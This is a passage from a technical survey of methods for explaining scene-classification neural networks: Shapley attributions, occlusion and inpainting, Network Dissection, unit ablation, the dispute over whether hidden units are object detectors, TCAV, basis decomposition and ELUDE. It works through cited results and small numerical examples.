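Minimal images can also exaggerate small differences between objects. If the probabilities track the class scores, the procedure deletes the wardrobe first, because removing it lowers the score less, and then keeps the bed, provided that the label would change without it. For a hundred bedrooms like this one, all the minimal images would contain the bed and none the wardrobe, though the separate effects of the two objects differ by only 0.05. The gap between beds and walls in the 2014 figures may exaggerate a real difference in the same way.

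Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the joint effect between the objects. One starts with neither object visible, adds them one at a time, and averages each object's contribution over all possible orders. Here there are two orders:

- bed: ½ · [(0.85 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.80)] = 0.425
- wardrobe: ½ · [(0.80 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.85)] = 0.375

The two values add up to 0.80, the effect of removing both. In general, if v(T) is the network's output when only the objects in set T are visible, the value of object i among n objects is

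φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all sets T that don't contain i. There are 2ⁿ combinations to test, more than a million for 20 objects, so in practice researchers sample some of them. The work on scene graphs used a sampling method of this kind alongside its removal of whole classes.

Shapley values still don't reveal that the bed and the wardrobe can replace each other. Imagine a second network that gives 0.525 for the bed alone and 0.475 for the wardrobe alone, with 0.90 for both and 0.10 for neither as before. The Shapley values are again 0.425 and 0.375, but now each object adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. One more number tells the two cases apart:

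v(both) − v(bed) − v(wardrobe) + v(neither).

This value is −0.65 for the first network and 0 for the second. A negative value means that the objects provide overlapping evidence. Computing it for a single pair requires no further runs of the network.

Evidence spread across a scene is the extreme case. Suppose a desert photograph has ten patches of sand, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability of "desert" from 0.10 to 0.90. Removing a single patch leaves the probability at 0.90. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.08, which divides the credit correctly, but the values would be the same if each patch independently added 0.08. Real scenes probably fall between these two cases, but Chen and colleagues' results with partly erased scenes suggest that they are closer to the first, where the patches are redundant.

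### What fills the hole

Removing a region from a photograph means painting something over it, usually flat grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the original. Networks learn from ordinary photographs, in which such patches are rare, so the predicted probability may fall because of the patch and not because the original content is missing. In a scene, the patch may even resemble an object. For example, a grey rectangle on the wall of a room could look like a screen or a whiteboard.

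The problem is clear in object photographs. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, a network gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for that label. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced the probability to 0.391. Greying out scattered pieces of the background reduced it to 0.003, although the car was still visible. Of 100,000 images with grey pieces, about a fifth received the label "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

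Blur has the opposite fault, because it can leave too much behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred only the bird in 1,000 bird photographs, Inception-v3 still classified 26.4% of them correctly, compared with 13.3% when grey replaced the bird. In a set of 2,000 images, even blurring the whole picture left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32. This could be a serious flaw for scenes, since blur preserves colour and rough layout, such as the band of blue above a band of yellow in a picture of a beach.

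Agarwal and Nguyen proposed using an inpainter, a generative network that fills a hole with content predicted from the rest of the image. When it replaced the birds, Inception-v3 classified 8.9% of the images correctly. Random noise brought accuracy down further, to 4.4%, but the inpainted images looked much more natural, and noise may confuse the network as well as remove the evidence. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish which filling is best.

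### Inpainting on ImageNet and Places365

Agarwal and Nguyen tested the idea with three ways of making heatmaps:

- Sliding patch moves a square of 29 by 29 pixels across the image and records the fall in probability at each position.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into about 50 irregular segments, hides many random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that estimates each segment's effect.
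- MP2, a simplified version of an earlier method called meaningful perturbation, enlarges a blurred area step by step until the probability falls to the level of chance. The blurred area is the heatmap.

The original sliding patch and LIME fill the removed region with grey, and MP2 fills it with blur. Agarwal and Nguyen changed only the filling and compared the results on 2,000 correctly classified images each from ImageNet and Places365. For each dataset, they used a separate ResNet-50 classifier and an inpainter trained on the same data. The table gives their deletion scores, which measure how high the probability stays as pixels are greyed out in order of their supposed importance, so lower scores are better.

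| Heatmap | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, inpainted | Places365, original | Places365, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| MP2 | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.208 | – | 0.215 | – |

Inpainting improved all three methods on both datasets. The improvement is fairly convincing because the test uses grey pixels, which if anything should favour the two methods that fill with grey. LIME with inpainting had the lowest score on both datasets, although Agarwal and Nguyen rank the inpainted version of MP2 first in their text.

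Scenes were also harder to explain. The best method's score was 44% below a random heatmap's on ImageNet, but only 26% below on the scenes in Places365. The original sliding patch did worse than random on scenes. Its square covers less than 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so the rest of the scene can usually supply the evidence it hides. The heatmap may therefore have recorded mainly how the network reacted to a grey square in different places. That would also explain why inpainting helped this method most on Places365, where it lowered the score by 24%, compared with 11% on ImageNet.

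In another test on both datasets, Agarwal and Nguyen enlarged the most highlighted patch and checked whether the network still recognised it. Inpainting helped the sliding patch and MP2 but made little difference to LIME. They also measured how well the heatmaps located the labelled object, but only on ImageNet, because Places365 has no labelled object to locate. Inpainting reduced the localisation error by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

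LIME's heatmaps were also less repeatable for scenes. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it five times per image, changing only the random combinations of hidden segments, and compared the heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.39 on Places365. Inpainting raised these averages to 0.65 and 0.50, so two explanations of the same scene prediction could still differ considerably. Repeatability improved most for images that were mainly of scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. For birds and medium-sized objects, the original LIME was sometimes more consistent.

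Choices other than how to fill the removed region also matter. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out that researchers poorly understand which settings account for the differences between removal methods. They compared many combinations of methods for segmenting the image, choosing what to hide, smoothing the masks and calculating the attributions.

### Evidence that the inpainter restores

An inpainter predicts missing content from its surroundings, which in a scene often indicate what was removed. Cutting the bed out of a bedroom leaves the bedside tables, the lamps and the edge of a rug, so the most plausible filling may be another bed. In a desert, the inpainter will probably fill a hole of any shape with sand.

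Suppose the network relies entirely on the bed and gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.90 with a bed and 0.10 without one. If the inpainter draws a new bed in 80% of its attempts, the average probability after removal is

0.8 · 0.90 + 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.74.

The measured effect of the bed is therefore 0.16, although the true effect of having no bed is 0.80. In the desert, every region could get a value near zero, leaving the heatmap almost blank even if the network used only the sand.

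Agarwal and Nguyen's own pictures contain milder examples. When a patch hid part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car. They also kept only the birds from 50 photographs and had the inpainter fill in the backgrounds, which then contained stray feathers and beaks. The inpainter was not trained for this task, but the result shows how readily it copies from whatever remains. This is harmless for most object photographs, because removing a whole dog from a lawn, for example, leaves mainly grass to copy.

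Whether the restored bed counts as an error depends on what one wants to measure. Inpainting estimates how much information a region adds to what the rest of the picture already implies. This is reasonable to measure, but it is different from whether the network used the region. If the surroundings make a bed predictable, replacing it by inpainting may have little effect even when the classification depends on it. The better scores on Places365 suggest that this problem did less harm than grey patches did, at least on average.

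More recent image editors can follow instructions about what to put in a region, which should reduce the risk of replacing a bed with another bed. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits a chosen element of a picture, such as the sky, to study models that combine vision and language. Its edits changed the models' overall representation of the image less than noise, masking or redrawing the whole picture did. *V-SEAM* treats this as a sign that the edits were precise. For a scene label, the result is ambiguous, because an edit that leaves most of the evidence in place would also change the representation very little.

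## Object detectors inside scene-trained networks

Erasing the bed from a bedroom photograph can show that the bed affected the classification, but not whether the network was responding to a bed, a pale rectangle or any patterned cloth. Finding that out requires examining the units between the image and the class score. In scene-trained networks, many of these units respond to objects that no training label named. Researchers disagree about how reliably they do so and whether they should be called "object detectors".

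### Asking people what a unit responds to

To label the units of Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN, their two copies of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues (2014) first measured which part of an image each unit depends on. They ran about 200,000 scene and object photographs through each network and kept those that activated each unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph they kept, placed a square of 11 by 11 random pixels at a different position in every copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They centred the resulting maps on the unit's strongest response and averaged them, which gave the unit's actual receptive field.

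At pool5, the last layer whose units have feature maps, this field was 72 pixels wide on average in Places-CNN, compared with a theoretical 195. That is about a tenth of the image's area instead of three quarters. The average for ImageNet-CNN was 70 pixels, so the kind of label made almost no difference. A region of this size can hold a lamp or a pillow but seldom the layout of a room, so if the network uses layout, it probably assembles it in the fully connected layers. The method may underestimate some fields. If a unit responds to a texture that covers a wide area, one small square hides little of it, and the activation may hardly change.

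For each unit, Zhou and colleagues then cut out the region that activated it in each of its top 60 images and showed the cut-outs to crowd workers. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six kinds, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless answers, each task included three images that the worker had to reject. A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the comparison of the six kinds included only those units.

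Of the 256 pool5 units in Places-CNN, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Units for the same object differed in what they responded to. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size or activity of the figures they detected. In ImageNet-CNN, 15 units detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs. Overall, the scene-trained network had more units for objects and scenes, while the object-trained one had more for object parts and simple elements.

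The detectors that emerged were mostly for objects that help tell scenes apart. Using annotated photographs from the SUN database, Zhou and colleagues identified the most informative object for each scene class and counted how many classes each object came first for. The number of pool5 units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.84 with this count, but only 0.54 with the object's overall frequency in the database. A few objects with many units, such as buildings, could have raised both correlations, but the gap between them suggests that scene labels lead a network to detect diagnostic objects and not merely common ones.

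The remaining 115 pool5 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units either had not finished learning or represent scenes by textures and parts. Showing workers small cut-outs probably made objects easier to name than a diffuse property such as openness, so these units may still contribute to a scene label.

Later researchers reused the occlusion procedure without the crowd workers. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* used a clustering algorithm to sort selected units from a network's fifth layer into seven groups by the image features that activated them.

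### Network Dissection

Crowd labelling is slow for networks with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced it with a calculation on Broden, the dataset in which annotators had already marked 1,197 concepts. For each unit k, the method has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold T(k) that only 0.5% of all the values in those maps exceed.
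3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by interpolation and keep the pixels that reach T(k). For image x, these pixels form the mask M(k, x).
4. Compare the masks with the pixels L(c, x) that carry concept c, using intersection over union (IoU) across the dataset:

   IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σₓ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|.

5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

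The sums in step 4 cover only images with labels of the same kind as c, such as object labels when c is an object.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels, all in images with object labels. The unit's masks then cover 50,000 pixels. If beds cover 200,000 pixels and 20,000 of these fall inside the masks, then

IoU = 20,000 / (50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000) = 0.087.

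The unit easily meets the method's standard for a bed detector, even though 60% of the pixels in its masks lie outside beds and 90% of bed pixels lie outside its masks. An overlap of about 9,600 pixels, or 19% of the masks, would be enough to pass. Even that overlap is far better than chance, since a random mask of the same size would overlap beds by about 1,000 pixels and have an IoU of 0.004.

For scenes, the threshold in step 2 makes the method favour compact concepts over those that fill the frame. If a concept covers a share f of the pixels and f is more than 0.5%, a unit whose masks lie entirely inside the concept has an IoU of 0.005/f. This falls below 0.04 once f exceeds 12.5%. In a collection of indoor photographs, a unit whose masks covered only walls could therefore fail to count as a wall detector because walls take up too much of the images. The exact limit varies because a unit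 may fire more or less often in the images that step 4 uses.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the work, supports this with an experiment that varied the threshold from the top 0.25% of values to the top 4%. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours, textures and large regions. At the strict threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose one both matched the colour brown. Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict threshold because it shows how the two units differ. But the later layers also receive the weaker responses, so a label based on the top 0.5% describes only part of what a unit contributes.

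Zhou and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method can't find a concept that is missing from Broden, and their example is the corner of a room, which might help to identify a scene. The method also can't recognise a concept that several units represent jointly.

### AlexNet layer by layer

Zhou and colleagues checked the automatic labels against descriptions written by people. The table shows how many units in each layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 had a description that other raters accepted, sorted by kind.

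| Kind of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All accepted, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Objects are the largest group from conv3 onwards. Even at conv5, though, 64 of the 194 units with accepted descriptions, or about a third, respond to a colour, texture, material or whole scene rather than to an object or its parts.

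Raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for these conv5 units, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. At conv1, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the descriptions. Some of the disagreements are about what kind of thing a unit responds to. For example, people described one conv4 unit as responding to windows, while Network Dissection matched it to a chequered texture. Both descriptions fit the unit's top images, but they would lead to quite different explanations of an office label.

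Bau and colleagues applied the method to every convolutional layer of two AlexNets, one trained on Places205 and the other on ImageNet. In both networks, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared by conv5. Scene training produced more detectors for high-level concepts, which Bau and colleagues attribute to scenes being made up of several objects, as Zhou's group had in 2014. The comparison may somewhat favour the scene-trained network. Its main measure is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so fifteen dog units count once. Much of Broden also comes from ADE20K, which contains the furniture and buildings of ordinary scenes.

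Retraining provides more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365. Of the 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their label. One unit that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls, after matching "white" and "crystalline" during the retraining. Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pasture and corral. Among the 117 units whose label changed, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. The labels therefore follow the training task, but a unit labelled "waterfall" may be responding to a white, streaky texture that waterfalls happen to have.

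Bau's group also tested whether single units are more meaningful than other directions in the same space. The 256 values at one position of conv5 form a list of numbers, f(x), and a random rotation Q turns it into a new list, Qf(x), in which every entry mixes all the original units. No information is lost, because a later layer can undo the rotation. Rotation cut the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, whereas the number would have stayed about the same if all directions were equally meaningful. After its later layers were retrained on Places365, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated values and 51.9% with the original ones. Individual units therefore match nameable concepts more than random directions do, although the network could classify scenes about as well if they didn't.

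### Switching units off

A label describes what activates a unit, but the unit might not affect the network's predictions. In the last layer, for example, unit k adds w(c, k) · h(k) to the score of class c. If its weight for "bedroom" is zero, the unit could detect beds perfectly without affecting the bedroom score. Ablation tests whether a unit has an effect by setting its output to zero and measuring how the predictions change. Because the experimenter changes nothing else, any difference must come from that unit.

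In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They lowered the activation threshold so that the masks covered the top 1% of values instead of the top 0.5%, and used a second network instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The second network's average IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so some of these labels may be wrong.

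For each scene class, they then removed each unit in turn and ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell. For "ski resort", the four most important units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. They ranked the units on training images and measured the accuracies below on separate images. The middle column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with both groups weighted equally, so guessing would give 50%. Guessing would give 0.27% in the right-hand column.

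| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the 512 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but left its overall accuracy nearly intact. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, and misclassifying every ski resort would account for at most 0.27 of that, so the removal also hurt recognition of other scenes, which presumably use some of the same units. The last row shows the reverse case, in which the 20 remaining units were nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts but useless for most other classes.

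The ski resort result was typical: on average over the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. That makes sense because snow or trees can help to identify many kinds of scene.

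The results show that these units matter to the classification, but not that their labels are right. If the "snow" unit actually responds to any bright, even surface, removing it would impair the classification of ski resorts just as much. One could test the label by editing the snow out of photographs and checking whether both the unit's activation and the "ski resort" score fall.

Removing one of several units that carry the same evidence may have little effect, as with objects in a photograph. Setting a unit to zero is less artificial than painting a grey patch on an image, because units are often zero anyway. In the last row of the table, however, 492 of the layer's 512 units are set to zero, which is very far from the network's normal operation.

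### Are they object detectors at all?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that none of these units deserves the name. In their view, the usual measures of selectivity, meaning how far a unit responds to one class and not to others, make units look much more specialised than they are. They compared several measures on the same units:

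- Precision is the share of a unit's most active images that belong to one class. It ignores all the other images of that class.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, compares the mean activation μ(A) for class A with the mean μ(¬A) for all other images: [μ(A) − μ(¬A)] / [μ(A) + μ(¬A)]. A unit that is off for every image except one has the highest possible value, 1.
- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does.
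- Maximum informedness is the best value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and thresholds. Recall is the share of the class above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it.

Most of the tests used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 721,536 images it classified correctly. One unit in layer fc6 had a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed them. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 were 5% of the class, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, and over 99% of the images that activated it above the corresponding threshold showed something else. No hidden unit tested had a recall at perfect precision above 0.08.

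The evidence for scene-trained networks is narrower. Gale and colleagues took the units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in three networks and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which belonged to one of the three bus classes. They measured precision over the 100 images that activated each unit most.

| Network | Bus units | Precision of the unit with the highest IoU | Highest precision of any bus unit |
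|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.45 and 0.53 (two units tied at an IoU of 0.15) | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.27 (IoU 0.17) | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.00 (IoU 0.11) | 0.58 |

None of the 49 units reaches the 75% that Zhou's group had required in 2014. IoU was also a poor guide to precision. Four GoogLeNet units trained on Places365 had an IoU of 0.11, but their precisions ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. A high IoU therefore shows only that a unit's strongest responses overlap with the concept more than with any other concept in the dataset. The unit may still respond strongly to other things, or often fail to respond when the object is present.

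The bus test is harsh in some respects. It counts a street photograph that ImageNet labels "traffic light" as an error even if the photograph contains a bus. A unit that responds to large vehicles in general would also do badly. If only 0.3% of images show buses, a precision of 0.53 is about 180 times what random selection would give.

The figure of over 99% false alarms also depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are, because even a moderately good test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. A detector that fired for 90% of Monarchs and only 8% of other images would have an informedness of 0.82. But Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images, so about 98% of the images that activated the detector would still show something else.

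### What the ablation results add to the dispute

Bau and colleagues published their ski resort results a few weeks after this challenge and don't mention it, but one of their tests bears on it. They used a simple threshold on the VGG-16 unit labelled "airplane" to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from everything else, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 2 · 0.856 − 1 = 0.71. The unit is clearly informative about airplanes, which no scene label had named, but less so than the butterfly unit that Gale's group refused to call a detector. The two groups report much the same facts about single units and mainly disagree about what to call the units. Gale and colleagues concede that the threshold for calling a unit a detector is a matter of terminology.

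The best reply, in effect, had appeared two years earlier in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). The paper responded to a finding by Morcos and colleagues that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues agreed about overall accuracy but measured each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing one unit that responded to beds changed overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

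For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class. With 365 classes, the worst-affected class will always show some loss, so Zhou and colleagues added a control. They rotated the layer at random, removed one direction of the rotated space, and rotated back. Removing these random directions caused smaller losses in the worst-affected class than removing real units did.

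They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. A scene class thus depends on a small group of units, and no single unit has to recognise its object reliably. For example, a dozen unreliable indications of a bed, a lamp and a curtain can together be enough to classify a scene reliably as a bedroom.

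Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units in this experiment hurts the matching classes most. They conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with the object. "Weakly" is hard to reconcile with a loss of 50 points, but the rest of their account could be right, since a white, streaky texture might be essential for recognising waterfalls without being specific to them. The combined evidence supports the modest claim that many units in scene-trained networks provide evidence about particular objects, and that the network uses this evidence. It does not justify telling a user that the network "saw a bed" whenever the bed unit is moderately active.

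A network trained without labels gives some independent support. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that switching off units selective for categories such as faces or scenes produced recognition errors that differed predictably from one category to another.

### Recent work on labelling units

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to find better labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) covers an AlexNet and a DenseNet161 trained on Places365. It replaces the fixed list of annotated concepts with models that can mark almost anything that can be named, and its labels can combine several concepts. In one of its comparisons, the average IoU was 0.077 with human annotations and 0.269 with the best of these models. Detection accuracy, a separate measure, hardly changed (0.362 and 0.369),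 so a higher IoU again didn't mean that a label predicted a unit's behaviour better.

Earlier searches for such combined labels covered only some of the possible combinations and could miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the label with the highest IoU. This removes one source of error, but it does not show that IoU is the right measure to maximise.

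A different approach tests each label on new images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 units in a late layer of an InceptionV3 network trained on scenes from SUN2012, then collected pictures of each labelled concept from Google Images. For 32 units, at least 80% of the pictures of the unit's concept activated it, and 29 of these units also responded significantly more strongly to those pictures than to others. The same procedure had already confirmed the labels of 19 units in a ResNet50V2 network trained on ADE20K.

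Testing on new images is an improvement, but the criterion mainly counts hits. The unit labelled "snowy mountain" responded to 95.0% of snowy mountains but also to 52.6% of other pictures. If any activation counts as a detection, its informedness is about 0.42, well below the values in the 2020 dispute. The researchers in that dispute could choose the best threshold, however, and a higher threshold might separate the two groups better here too.

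Other researchers combine many units to locate a concept instead of looking for the single best one. *CE-FAM* (2025) adds up the units' feature maps with learned weights, because the unit most strongly associated with a concept did not always locate it best. Its experiments include a ResNet18 trained on Places365 and use Broden to test how well different methods locate a concept in an image. For simple properties such as colour, a few units were enough, and including more could add noise.

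## Splitting a scene prediction into named concepts

If several units represent a concept together, labelling them one at a time will miss it. Another approach treats the values of a layer's n units as coordinates, so that each image becomes a point in an n-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which the presence of a concept increases. A unit that detects beds is a special case in which the direction follows a single axis.

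Concept directions suit scene labels because the concept doesn't have to be outlined in the image. For example, a researcher can use photographs of open views to look for an openness direction, even though no annotated object corresponds to openness. Showing that the name fits the direction and that the network uses the direction is harder.

### Testing one concept at a time

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether openness matters to the label "desert", a user would take four steps:

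1. Collect photographs of open views and a set of random photographs, run both through the network, and record the activations f(x) at a chosen layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the open views, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each desert photograph x, calculate how fast the class score S(c) changes as the activations move along v:

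   D(x) = ∇S(c) · v, with the gradient taken at f(x).

4. Count the photographs for which D(x) is positive. Their share of all the desert photographs is the TCAV score.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

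Some experiments needed only about 30 pictures of a concept, which the researchers found with a search engine. In a convolutional layer, a concept's vector has a separate weight for each unit at each position. It can therefore distinguish blue at the top of the picture from blue at the bottom, while Grad-CAM's averaging can erase that difference.

The score doesn't measure the size of an effect. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a 1, while one that raises it greatly in 90% of them gets 0.9. If v comes from the last layer before the class scores, the gradient is the class's weight vector for every photograph, so D(x) is always the same and a single run can only give a score of 0 or 1.

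The vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures of CEOs contained many suits. Similarly, open views contain a lot of sky, so a vector for openness may represent sky instead. Kim and colleagues also describe relative vectors, which separate pictures of two related concepts instead of separating pictures of one concept from random pictures. One way to apply this to scenes would be to compare open and enclosed views that show equal amounts of sky.

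### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

TCAV scores for bed, lamp and pillow could all be high without showing how much of the evidence for "bedroom" the three concepts cover together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, addressed this by splitting up the class's weight vector w. They write it as a sum of concept directions q₁ to qₙ and a remainder r:

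w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r.

If h is the vector of values that reaches the last layer, the class score splits in the same way:

S(c) = b(c) + s₁(q₁ · h) + … + sₙ(qₙ · h) + r · h.

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. In a network with average pooling, each term also has its own heatmap, and these heatmaps, including the remainder's, add up to the CAM map. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), this method and TCAV derive concept directions the same way and differ mainly in which layer they use and what they do with the directions.

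Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers for 660 kinds of objects and parts on about 30,000 images from the Broden dataset. To decompose a class's weight vector, they added one concept vector at a time, each time choosing the one that left the shortest remainder, and allowed only positive coefficients.

In one example, the named concepts that contributed most to the label "living room" were wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.25%), while the remainder contributed 40.2%. For a photograph of a topiary garden, the contributions included hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%), tail (6.6%) and sheep (4.5%). The animal terms might make sense if the bushes were shaped like animals.

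Zhou and colleagues require positive coefficients because people find negated concepts harder to understand, so evidence against a label goes into the remainder. Suppose a layer has two units, one for beds and one for cars, and the weights for "bedroom" are 3 and −1. The decomposition gives bed a coefficient of 3 and car a coefficient of 0, and the remainder is (0, −1). The explanation omits the car, although its negative weight means that cars count against the label.

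The restrictions are still necessary, because the size of the remainder is informative only if the method limits the signs of the coefficients and the number of concepts. A ResNet18 has 512 values before its last layer. Without these limits, 660 directions in that 512-dimensional space can generally reproduce any weight vector exactly, leaving no remainder even if the directions are random.

For scene classification with a ResNet50, the remainder averaged 65.9%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that their concepts do not explain most of the network's behaviour. If 65.9% is a ratio of lengths, the concepts still account for 1 − 0.659² = 57% of the squared length of w, so whether they explain most of the behaviour depends on the measure. Zhou and colleagues add that the remainder might not disappear even with a very large dictionary, because a network may use features that match no human concept.

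Crowd workers rated these explanations as more reasonable than those from CAM, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection, with 200 ratings from at least 40 people for each comparison. The ratings show that people found the explanations convincing, but not that the explanations are correct. In one case, the concept "airplane" contributed to a VGG16 network's correct prediction of "crosswalk", and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. The "airplane" direction may also have responded to something other than airplanes. The concept classifiers for VGG16 had a mean average precision (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.69, so some directions probably responded to things other than their named concepts.

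### ELUDE

*ELUDE*, short for "Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled Decomposition" (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), starts from the network's predictions instead of its weights. It examines how many of the predictions can be reproduced from a list of what is in each photograph, and how much more information is needed for the rest.

For an image x, the vector A(x) uses ones and zeros to record which attributes, such as bed or sky, annotators marked as present. The network's predicted label is ŷ, and f(x) is the vector of values before the network's last layer. ELUDE fits two linear models in sequence.

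In stage one, it chooses weights W for the attributes to minimise

Σₙ loss(ŷₙ, W A(xₙ)) + λ‖W‖₁.

The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the network's label a high probability. The term ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It penalizes every nonzero weight, so most weights become zero and the explanation stays short.

In stage two, ELUDE keeps W and adds information from the network itself, choosing U and V to minimise

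Σₙ loss(ŷₙ, W A(xₙ) + V U f(xₙ)).

The matrix U compresses f(x) into r numbers, and V converts them into amounts added to the class scores. The number r is called the rank, and keeping it small makes this unnamed part simple enough to inspect.

The order of the stages matters. If both parts were fitted together without limiting the rank, the second part could copy the network's last layer, leaving nothing for the attributes to explain. Fitting the attributes first credits them with everything they can predict, including whatever the unnamed features could predict equally well.

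Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They used annotated photographs from ADE20K, 11,839 to fit the explanation and 3,947 to test it. They also trained a linear model on the network's own features, using the same photographs, to find an upper limit on the explanation's performance. This limit shows how much is lost just by explaining the network with a dataset other than its training data.

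| Labels to reproduce | Attributes used | Attributes alone | With unnamed dimensions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 6 of 112 | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
| 16 groups of scenes | 29 of 112 | 46.2% | over 70% with 4, over 75% with 8 | 78.0% |
| 365 scenes | chosen from 660 | not given | over 65% with 32, over 70% with 64 | not given |

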